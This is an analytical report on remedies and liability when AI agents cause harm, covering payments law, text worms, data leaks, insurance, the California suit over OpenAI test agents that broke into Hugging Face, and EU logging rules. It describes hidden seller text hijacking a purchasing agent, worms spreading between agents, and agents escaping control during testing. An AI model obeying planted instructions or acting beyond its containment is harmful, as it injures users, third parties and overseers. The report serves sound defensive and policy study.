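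| The agent bought the wrong thing | Shop | Proof that the order matched both the shop's listing and the consumer's instructions |

The filter belongs in the last row. The shop sent what the agent ordered, but may be unable to show what the consumer told the agent to buy. Shops normally defend themselves with data about the customer's device, location and browsing, but when an agent places the order, those data often describe the agent company's servers instead.

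A signed record of the consumer's instructions could fill this gap. EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card networks, published a draft framework in September for checking whether an agent's purchase falls within the consumer's instructions. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that the draft doesn't yet require merchants to do anything.

### Purchases that the user authorised but did not want

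In American law, the test for whether a payment was authorised depends on how the agent paid. For credit cards, Regulation Z counts a payment as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that this arguably covers payments by an agent that exceeded its instructions. The consumer can still dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed.

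Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, offers less protection. A consumer who gives an agent the means to pay has generally authorised its payments, including ones they never intended. The law firm FBT Gibbons gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong filter at double the price, where the consumer may have no right to dispute the purchase.

The law firm Goodwin considers the division of losses between customers and banks clear enough, but CBA, a trade association for consumer banks, says it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents.

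Better records won't resolve every dispute. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight that meets all the user's stated preferences but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user could argue that a usable connection was an implied condition. A signed copy of the instructions would not settle the argument, because nobody wrote that condition down.

The card networks have begun to write their own rules for agents. By April 2026, Visa's rulebook required identity checks and a substitute card number, called a token, for agents' purchases. Mastercard's public transaction rules did not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons.

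Chargeflow reports that under the 24 October edition of Visa's rules, a registered agent provider may buy only within criteria the cardholder has set, and an order confirmation must remain available for at least 120 days. The cardholder is responsible for anything the provider does, as if the cardholder had made the payment. Read literally, this rule covers even purchases outside the criteria. But Visa has not created a dispute procedure for agents or explained how an issuer should apply the rule. TinyFish's *Who Pays to Unwind It* notes that the existing dispute codes have no category for an agent that misread its user's intent.

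Consumers in the EU can often avoid the question of authority because they have a right of withdrawal. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, describes this in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) as the right to cancel a purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. A consumer who can return the filter this way doesn't have to prove that the agent made a mistake.

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act with rules for software that makes contracts for consumers. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a user would choose whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet certain criteria, or none. Even a user who chose none would have to confirm a contract that earned the agent's provider a commission. According to the proposal's explanatory text, consumers do not waive their rights by using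 an agent.

The proposal leaves each country to decide who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction. It also doesn't directly address sellers who hide instructions for agents on a product page, as the glove firm's seller did. As a business, the firm would not have a consumer's right of withdrawal either.

In July the British government consulted on whether the concepts of consent and liability for unauthorised transactions in its payment rules still work for AI agents, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow had found no published response by mid-November.

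### Bank transfers and stablecoins

The glove firm can't use the card dispute process, because its agent paid by bank transfer.

| | Credit card | Bank transfer | Stablecoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main way to recover the money | A dispute through the issuer | A request to the recipient, or a legal claim | A request to the recipient, or a legal claim |
| Can anyone act without the recipient's consent? | Yes, under the network's rules | Sometimes, for instance by court order | Some issuers can freeze tokens, usually at an authority's request |
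| Who bears the loss if nobody recovers it | Often the shop | Usually the payer | The payer |

The firm's bank can ask the seller's bank to return the money, but a seller who planted the instructions is unlikely to agree. The firm's own bank may owe it nothing. In the United States, for example, a bank and a business customer can agree on a security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

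When a fraudster persuades an American consumer to send money by wire transfer or bank payment app, the payment counts as authorised, and the victim gets a refund only if the provider chooses to give one, according to Rust (2026) in *Statement for the Record*, written for the Consumer Federation of America.

FBT Gibbons describes x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent receive a bill from a website and pay it without human involvement. The agent pays in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, such as one dollar. The payment settles instantly, and neither the payer nor a bank has a right to reverse it. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but most wait for a court order or a request from the police or another authority. An operator who wants purchases to be reversible should restrict which payment methods the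 agent can use, because there may be no remedy afterwards.

### Recalling a message or taking down a post

An email program's "undo send" button usually works by holding the message for a few seconds before delivery, which delays the commit point without reversing anything. Some office systems can delete a delivered message from colleagues' mailboxes, but not from another company's mail server.

Even successful deletion may come too late. If the old supplier in the glove example has already promised its stock to another customer, a correction may repair the relationship without getting the delivery back.

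Published content is easier to remove, because a platform can delete a post without asking the people who read it. The operator can delete posts from its own account, but needs the host's help with anything the agent published elsewhere. The law sometimes requires hosts to help. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to let people report illegal content, and the American Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent. Neither law guarantees removal of an agent's post about a supplier that is merely inaccurate, and deleting the original doesn't delete copies that readers have saved.

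When a message hijacks the agents that read it, the main problem is the copies they send. A text worm contains instructions for each agent to send the same text to others. Chan and colleagues suggest that whoever runs the channel between the agents could unsend the worm or take it down.

Speed matters because the number of copies can grow exponentially. If every hijacked agent hijacks three more in each round, one agent becomes 364 after five rounds:

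1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364.

Deleting the first message at that point achieves almost nothing. The administrator has to find every copy and block further sending. Even imperfect filters can help. If they stop more than two-thirds of the copies, each hijacked agent passes the worm to fewer than one other on average, and the outbreak dies down. But a worm that changes its wording could get past a filter that looks for fixed text.

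Clearing the channel also doesn't remove the text from the memory of agents that saved it. Those agents may start sending it again, so each operator has to check its own agents. The administrator can block an operator who refuses, but can't repair that operator's agents.

### What remains after a data leak

If an agent reveals a password, the operator can change it to prevent further access, but this doesn't retrieve files someone has already downloaded. A leaked customer list is worse because the customers can't change their names or medical histories.

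The remaining steps limit what others can do with the data. The operator can use its logs to work out what the agent disclosed and tell the people affected, who can then watch for fraud or suspicious messages. The GDPR requires companies to notify people when a breach puts them at high risk. But people who are notified still have to do much of the work of protecting themselves.

Recovery is more plausible if the recipient is known and willing to cooperate. Chan and colleagues list a protocol for forgetting confidential information from an interaction as a possible piece of agent infrastructure. It would be useless against a thief, but two companies' agents could use it after a negotiation in which one disclosed too much. The recipient would have to delete the information from its agent's memory, its logs and its backups, and the other company would struggle to confirm that no copy remained.

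Chan and colleagues also say that standard rollback processes could address actions such as the theft of sensitive information. That seems too optimistic for information that has left the operator's control. Limiting what the agent can read, or where it can send data, offers much better protection.

### A trade that reverses if one agent manipulates the other

The parties to a deal can agree on a remedy before anything goes wrong. Chan and colleagues propose that two users let their agents trade on condition that the deal is void if an independent party finds that one agent jailbroke the other, that is, manipulated it into ignoring its restrictions. The independent party could be an automatic monitor.

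They don't set out a procedure, but escrow, in which an outsider holds the money until both sides have met their obligations, would be one way to do it:

1. Before trading, both users choose the monitor, define manipulation and set a deadline for complaints.
2. The buyer's agent pays into the escrow account.
3. The monitor examines the messages and web pages that the agents exchanged.
4. If it finds manipulation, the buyer gets the money back. Otherwise the seller gets it after the deadline.

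In the glove example, the monitor would find white text telling the agent to order 400 cartons, and the firm would get its €18,000 back because the seller would have consented to this in advance. A dishonest seller would prefer to avoid such a clause, so the firm would need to forbid its agent to buy without one.

Hidden text is an easy case. It is harder to judge a seller's agent that claims prices will rise at midnight, or that buries an important condition in a long message. The parties would have to agree on what separates persuasion from manipulation, and a vague definition would give a buyer who regrets the deal an excuse to back out.

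If manipulation is rare, most of the monitor's findings could be false alarms, as with other detectors, and each false alarm would make an honest seller lose a sale. A person could review each finding before the money moves, but that would make the service slower and more expensive.

A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when set conditions hold, could reverse a transaction automatically. But Chan and colleagues caution that such contracts need a reliable digital source for any fact about the physical world. The program could return tokens, but someone would still have to send back any physical goods and check their condition.

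### Why merchants may resist easy reversals

A refund moves a loss to somebody else, who may have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues expect merchants to object that they can't predict demand if agents' orders are reversed at widely varying rates. A shop might order more filters from its supplier and then have half of them returned. Reviewing refund requests also takes labour.

Card networks add a penalty for shops with too many disputes. Chargeflow works through an invented shop where customers dispute 0.6% of ordinary orders and 6% of agents' orders. If agents place a fifth of the orders, the overall rate is

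0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 1.68%.

Visa's usual threshold in the EU and the United States is 1.5%, although Visa counts disputes and fraud reports somewhat differently and applies the threshold only to shops with at least 1,500 of them a month. No public source gives the real dispute rate for agents' orders, but the example shows why a shop might block agents even if most of their purchases cause no trouble.

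Some customers will abuse refunds. Goodwin warns that a consumer who dislikes what the agent chose has an incentive to claim that the goods aren't what they agreed to buy. The shop may be unable to tell this consumer from one whose agent made a mistake.

Chan and colleagues accept that governments may have to require reversals where the benefits outweigh these costs. They point to the American law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. Requiring reversals would spread the cost across all customers through higher prices.

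### Do premiums and deductibles restore care?

Easy refunds create moral hazard. Users may be less careful, and developers have less reason to build good oversight tools if someone else pays for their agents' mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance terms as a remedy, such as charging users a premium for access to rollbacks and a deductible, the part of each loss that the insurance doesn't cover.

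Whether this works depends on the numbers. Suppose checking an agent's orders takes €30 worth of a user's time each month and reduces the chance of a €1,000 mistake that month from 5% to 1%. The user's expected loss falls by €40, from €50 to €10, so checking is worthwhile. The table assumes that the insurer charges only what it expects to pay out.

| Cover | Monthly premium | User's expected total cost with checking | Without checking | Cheaper choice |
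|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €40 | €50 | Check |
| Full | €50 | €80 | €50 | Don't check |
| €200 deductible | €40 | €72 | €50 | Don't check |
| €800 deductible | €2 | €40 | €42 | Check |
| Full, with a lower premium for users who check | €10 or €50 | €40 | €50 | Check |

A flat premium doesn't restore care, because the user pays it either way. A deductible does so only if it exceeds the cost of checking divided by the reduction in risk:

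€30 / (0.05 − 0.01) = €750.

The user would then have to bear three-quarters of each loss, which defeats much of the purpose of insurance. Making checks easier would help more. If they took only €5 worth of time, a deductible of just over €125 would be enough.

The discount in the last row gives full cover and keeps the incentive to check, but the insurer has to know which users actually check. A log of approvals is poor evidence of this when users approve nearly every request. Insurers could instead set premiums by how often an agent makes mistakes. Chan and colleagues note that oversight layers could supply data for this by recording which agents' actions people reject most often. Charging the developer for a high error rate would also give it a reason to improve the agent, which a user's deductible does only indirectly.

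### What protection covers so far

According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection the company has announced for agents' mistakes applies only if the agent is registered and has sent the company an authenticated statement of what the customer wanted to buy. Chargeflow could find nothing on whether American Express or the merchant would bear the cost.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026 for some American subscribers, requires the user to review the items and total before each purchase, then confirm it with a fingerprint or similar check. Cards keep their usual protection for eligible disputes, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). Chargeflow adds that, under OpenAI's terms, the company doesn't fund refunds unless the law requires it, so users have reason to check what they approve.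 OpenAI expects eventually to let users approve purchases in advance within spending limits, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*. That would bring back the disputes about what an instruction meant.

Merchants can buy guarantees from companies that screen orders for fraud. These guarantees often reimburse merchants only for disputes over unauthorised payments, but many complaints about agents concern a wrong item or price. A reimbursed dispute still counts towards the card network's dispute threshold. Chargeflow advises merchants to ask whether a guarantee covers orders placed by agents.

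### When the remaining remedy is a lawsuit

Someone harmed by an agent may have no contract with its operator and no card payment to dispute. A court can still order the operator to pay or change its conduct. Unlike a refund request, a court order doesn't depend on the operator's consent, but it requires an identifiable defendant and evidence.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the intrusion at Hugging Face and other incidents. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

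IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two legal claims. The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organisations' systems. It also alleges that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning an activity that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

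OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It also points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and charge each defendant penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted each of the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered, each defendant would owe $44 million.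 The orders to change OpenAI's testing could therefore matter more than the penalties.

Little of this would repair the damage already done. The state also seeks the return of money or property that OpenAI gained through unfair competition, but that is different from compensating Hugging Face for its investigation. A judgment also can't make anyone forget the non-public data that, according to the complaint, OpenAI's models accessed on Australian government websites in June. If the suit succeeds, its main practical effect would be to give OpenAI and its competitors a financial reason to contain their agents before the next test.

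Liability could also make companies less open. The count of more than 80 incidents comes from OpenAI itself, and Bonta has publicly used it against the company, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Another developer might conclude that it is safer to investigate less or record less. A legal duty to keep logs and report incidents would weaken that incentive, but current reporting laws cover few incidents.

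## How many agents and actions do these mechanisms cover?

Most of the mechanisms described so far help only if somebody has set them up in advance. Khan's checkpoint let no unapproved action through in 1,600 runs, but it doesn't protect a firm that hasn't installed it. Experiments like this measure how well a mechanism works on agents that already use it. The total harm it prevents also depends on its coverage, the share of agents or actions it reaches.

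### Three gaps that multiply

Some agents are not covered by any of these mechanisms. They carry no ID, their operators keep no log, and no monitor checks what they do. The obvious example is a fraudster's agent on a private computer, but the same may be true of a careless hobbyist's agent.

An agent whose actions are logged can still act through a channel that the log doesn't cover. For example, an office agent might send a file through a private webmail account. Zhao points out that adding fields to the log can't reveal such an action, so detecting it requires a second recorder that the action can't bypass.

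Other harms have no remedy even when everybody knows about them. Nobody can make a thief forget a customer list.

Invented numbers show how these gaps combine. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 harmful actions in a month and 60% of agents have logs. If logged agents are as likely to do harm as the rest, they account for 600 of the actions. Their operators notice 80% of these, or 480, and can undo half of those, or 240:

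0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

24% of the harmful actions end in a repair, even though every rate is at least one half. The 80% already accounts for harmful actions taken through unrecorded paths. For example, if the logs capture nine in ten harmful actions and the operators notice eight in nine of those, the operators notice 80% of all harmful actions.

| Change | Harmful actions repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 24% |
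| 70% of agents have logs, not 60% | 28% |
| Operators notice 90%, not 80% | 27% |
| Operators can undo 60%, not 50% | 29% |

An improvement of ten percentage points helps most where the rate is lowest, so a company that already notices most harmful actions would gain more from better backups than from a better detector.

The calculation assumes that agents with and without logs do harm at the same rate. This is probably too optimistic, because people who plan to misuse an agent have a reason to avoid logging. If agents without logs did harm at three times the rate of the others, logged agents would account for only a third of the harmful actions, and the share repaired would fall to about 13%. But a victim can sometimes notice harm without the operator's log, as Hugging Face did, which would raise the share.

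### What the makers of 30 agents disclose

Nobody knows what share of agents have logs, but there is some evidence on what well-known products offer. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 general-purpose agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code and Microsoft Copilot Studio. They filled in 45 fields for each from public information available by 31 December 2025, but did not test how the agents behaved.

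| What the public information shows | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Detailed traces of the agent's actions, with its reasoning | 10 |
| Summaries of the reasoning, without detailed traces | 6 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| A stable user-agent string and published IP addresses | 7 |
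| Traffic that resembles an ordinary Chrome browser's | 6 |
| Cryptographically signed requests | 1 |
| A bug bounty or another programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |

The traces are mainly for the agent's own user. Outsiders, such as a bank or a victim, would need a way to identify the agent, and far fewer products offer one. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, although Google has since begun signing some of its agents' requests. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI.

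The figure of 20 for stop options does not measure how well those options work. Some business platforms only let a firm stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so stopping one misbehaving agent would interrupt all the others. Khan's tests also showed that an action can take effect after the software has reported a cancellation.

The Index has no field for how companies handle incidents. Its closest measure is a count of 18 programmes for reporting security flaws, which are designed for people who find a weakness in the product. They might not help the old supplier in the glove example, who would be reporting a cancelled contract. The Index also lists eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns, which shows that problems became public but not how the companies dealt with them.

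The number of agents with a stop option may well be higher than 20, because an undocumented feature may still exist. Staufer and colleagues wrote "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" only when they had confirmed that a feature was absent. A business platform may describe its stop controls only to paying customers. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of them gave substantive comments, so such omissions could easily have gone uncorrected.

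The sample probably makes agents in general look better documented than they are. To qualify, an agent needed a large audience or a prominent developer, and it had to be available to the public. The last requirement excludes agents that companies use only internally, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing.

### What Microsoft says about repairing harm

The Index has no field for repairs either. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (August 2026), Simons, Saeri and colleagues looked for commitments on repairs and related subjects in 21 public documents from Microsoft. They searched for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and sorted 142 of them under 16 headings, such as logging, error remediation and incident disclosure.

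Logging was well documented, with 19 passages. Error remediation had 15, but "remediation" usually referred to fixing a security problem. Simons and colleagues concluded that the language was "not a commitment" to put things right for people whom an agent had harmed. The documents describe a product that can block an agent's risky actions while the agent is running, but contain no commitment to an emergency shutdown.

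Simons and colleagues called incident disclosure "thin and inconsistent". Microsoft, for instance, stated that no "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from AI malfunction. That claim is hard to interpret without knowing what the company counts as one.

The documents were strongest on matters that help Microsoft sell products, such as agent identities and security software, and weakest where a promise could cost the company money or invite blame. Other companies have similar incentives, but a study of one company can't show whether the pattern holds across the industry. Simons and colleagues chose Microsoft partly because it publishes an unusual amount about AI governance, so companies that publish less may show even larger gaps. As with the Index, Microsoft may have practices that the documents don't mention. No one has checked whether a second team would sort the passages the same way.

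A later assessment, *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), looked at software instead of company statements. In October 2026, it graded 30 public agent repositories on a scale from 0 to 7. The scale covers 40 capabilities, including limits on the agent's runs and controls on its consequential actions. Seventeen repositories received a 1, one received a 2, and the other twelve received no grade because the language models judging them had not seen the necessary files.

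We can learn little about the agents from these grades, even though they look alarming. Any grade above 2 requires evidence from running the agent, but Naik and colleagues used only code and documentation. When they changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 grades stayed the same. The study mainly shows how hard it is to tell from the outside whether an agent's safeguards work.

### Agents on their operators' own computers

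A model provider can log only what reaches its own computers. How much that is depends on where the harness and the model run.

| Arrangement | What the model provider can log | What the provider can shut off |
|---|---|---|
| The provider runs both the harness and the model | Prompts, tool calls and results | The whole agent |
| The harness runs on the user's computer and calls the provider's model | Prompts, requested tool calls and any results the harness sends back | The model, but not programs already running on the user's computer |
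| The harness and a downloaded model both run on the user's computer | Nothing | Nothing |

Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, can run the model without contacting its developer. The developer then has no account to close and can't take back the copy. The harness may still write a log, but the operator controls the disk it is stored on and can delete the log or never turn logging on. Seven of the 30 products in the Index have an open-source framework or harness, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. An operator with some programming skill can remove the logging or the approval prompts from this software.

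There are good reasons to run a model this way. Hugging Face used a downloaded model to investigate the July intrusion so that stolen passwords would stay inside the company. Running an attacker's agent on a downloaded model would also hide it from every model provider.

A few companies can still monitor many agents, because almost all the non-Chinese agents in the Index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer warns that a fault in one model could spread to hundreds of agents, but adds that the concentration also creates opportunities for monitoring. If a provider improves its monitoring, the improvement applies to every agent that uses its models. Such monitoring is least effective against deliberate misuse, because an operator who expects the provider to intervene can switch to a downloaded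 model.

Reports from services can fill part of this gap. If the glove firm had run its agent and model entirely on an office computer, the seller, the bank and the mail gateway would still have their own records of what the agent did through them. Only the false entry in the firm's own stock database would leave no trace elsewhere. But services' logs are more useful for finding out what an agent did than why, since they don't include the text it read.

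Their reports also miss local actions, such as deleting files on the operator's computer. Even when an agent contacts services, the harm may be spread too thinly for anyone to notice. If it sent one fraudulent refund request to each of 500 shops, each shop would have one unremarkable log entry. Somebody would have to collect the entries and recognise that they belonged together, which is difficult if the requests look like a person's browsing. Signed receipts would make the matching easier, but Figuera found no service that issued them.

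### Who pays and who benefits

Coverage grows most easily when the party that pays for a mechanism also benefits from it. An operator that pays for backups can restore its own data after an accident, whatever other companies do. Adoption is harder for mechanisms that mainly protect people outside the organisation that pays for them, or that become useful only after many organisations have adopted them.

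| Mechanism | Who pays | Who benefits most | Does it work for a single adopter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness log, backups, approval gate | Operator | Operator | Yes |
| Blocking suspicious requests | Service | The service and its customers | Yes |
| Monitoring model calls | Model provider | People whom the agents might harm | Yes, for agents that use its models |
| Agent IDs and signed requests | Agent providers and services | Services and victims | Hardly, until the other side takes part |
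| Signed receipts | Services | Principals and auditors | Only for actions at that service |
| Revocation across services | Credential issuers and services | Principals and possible victims | Only where services enforce it |
| Public incident reports | The company that had the incident | Other companies and the public | Hardly, since the lessons go to others |

Agent IDs show why shared mechanisms start slowly. A signature helps only if the agent's provider signs the request and the service checks it. If 20% of agents sign, 20% of services check, and agents and services meet at random, services can verify the agent in

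0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of encounters. If both shares rise to 60%, the result is 36%. The first providers to sign therefore pay the full cost of signing for very little benefit.

Companies that serve many websites can shorten this stage. When Cloudflare or Akamai checks signatures automatically for all the websites that use the feature, the owners don't have to build anything. Nobody is in an equivalent position for receipts. A payment network could come close by requiring a receipt before it settles an agent's purchase, but this would not cover emails or database changes.

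Companies have the weakest incentives to publish incident reports. A company that publishes one risks its reputation and may give a plaintiff evidence, while its competitors can learn from the mistake without taking those risks. Simons and colleagues, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that the benefits of making society more resilient are so widely spread that individual organisations invest too little in it. The weak disclosures they found at Microsoft fit this explanation but don't prove it.

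Approval gates and monitoring also benefit outsiders, but an operator deciding how much to spend on them may consider only its own losses. In the glove example, the firm might decide that a €30 monthly check isn't worth the time, without counting what a cancelled contract would cost the old supplier. Liability could make the firm count that cost, if the supplier can trace the email and prove what happened.

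### The EU's duty to keep logs

A law can require logging even where operators and providers have little reason to pay for it. The EU's AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events ...".

The logs must record events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the operator monitor it in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The article has no such list for an agent that screens job applicants, so it doesn't expressly require that agent's logs to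 include the recipient of an email or the arguments of a tool call.

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended use, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). One group of high-risk systems is safety components in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as lifts, toys and vehicles. The other is systems for listed purposes, including employment decisions, credit scoring and insurance pricing, unless they pose no significant risk of harm. The purchasing agent belongs to neither group, but the same model and harness could fall under Article 12 if a company sold them for choosing whom to hire.

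The duty does not yet apply, because it is among the high-risk rules that the EU postponed in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the duty's start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for safety components and products. The stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Even after those dates, the rules won't cover many systems. The European Union exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the rules start, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. A company that began selling a hiring agent in November 2027 could still sell it in 2029 without meeting Article 12, as long as the design stayed the same. Agents change often, so how many stay exempt will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model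 counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The regulation also moves AI in machinery to the EU's separate machinery law, which is due to get equivalent requirements by August 2028. For certain other products, the Commission can limit the AI Act's logging rules where existing product law gives at least the same protection.

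The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies to providers only "to the extent such logs are under their control", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. If the agent runs on a customer's computer, the provider may have no logs to keep. Article 26 puts a similar duty on the operator, whose copy may be the only one in that case. Neither article requires a second party to record the actions, so an operator could comply with a log that no outsider can check for missing actions.
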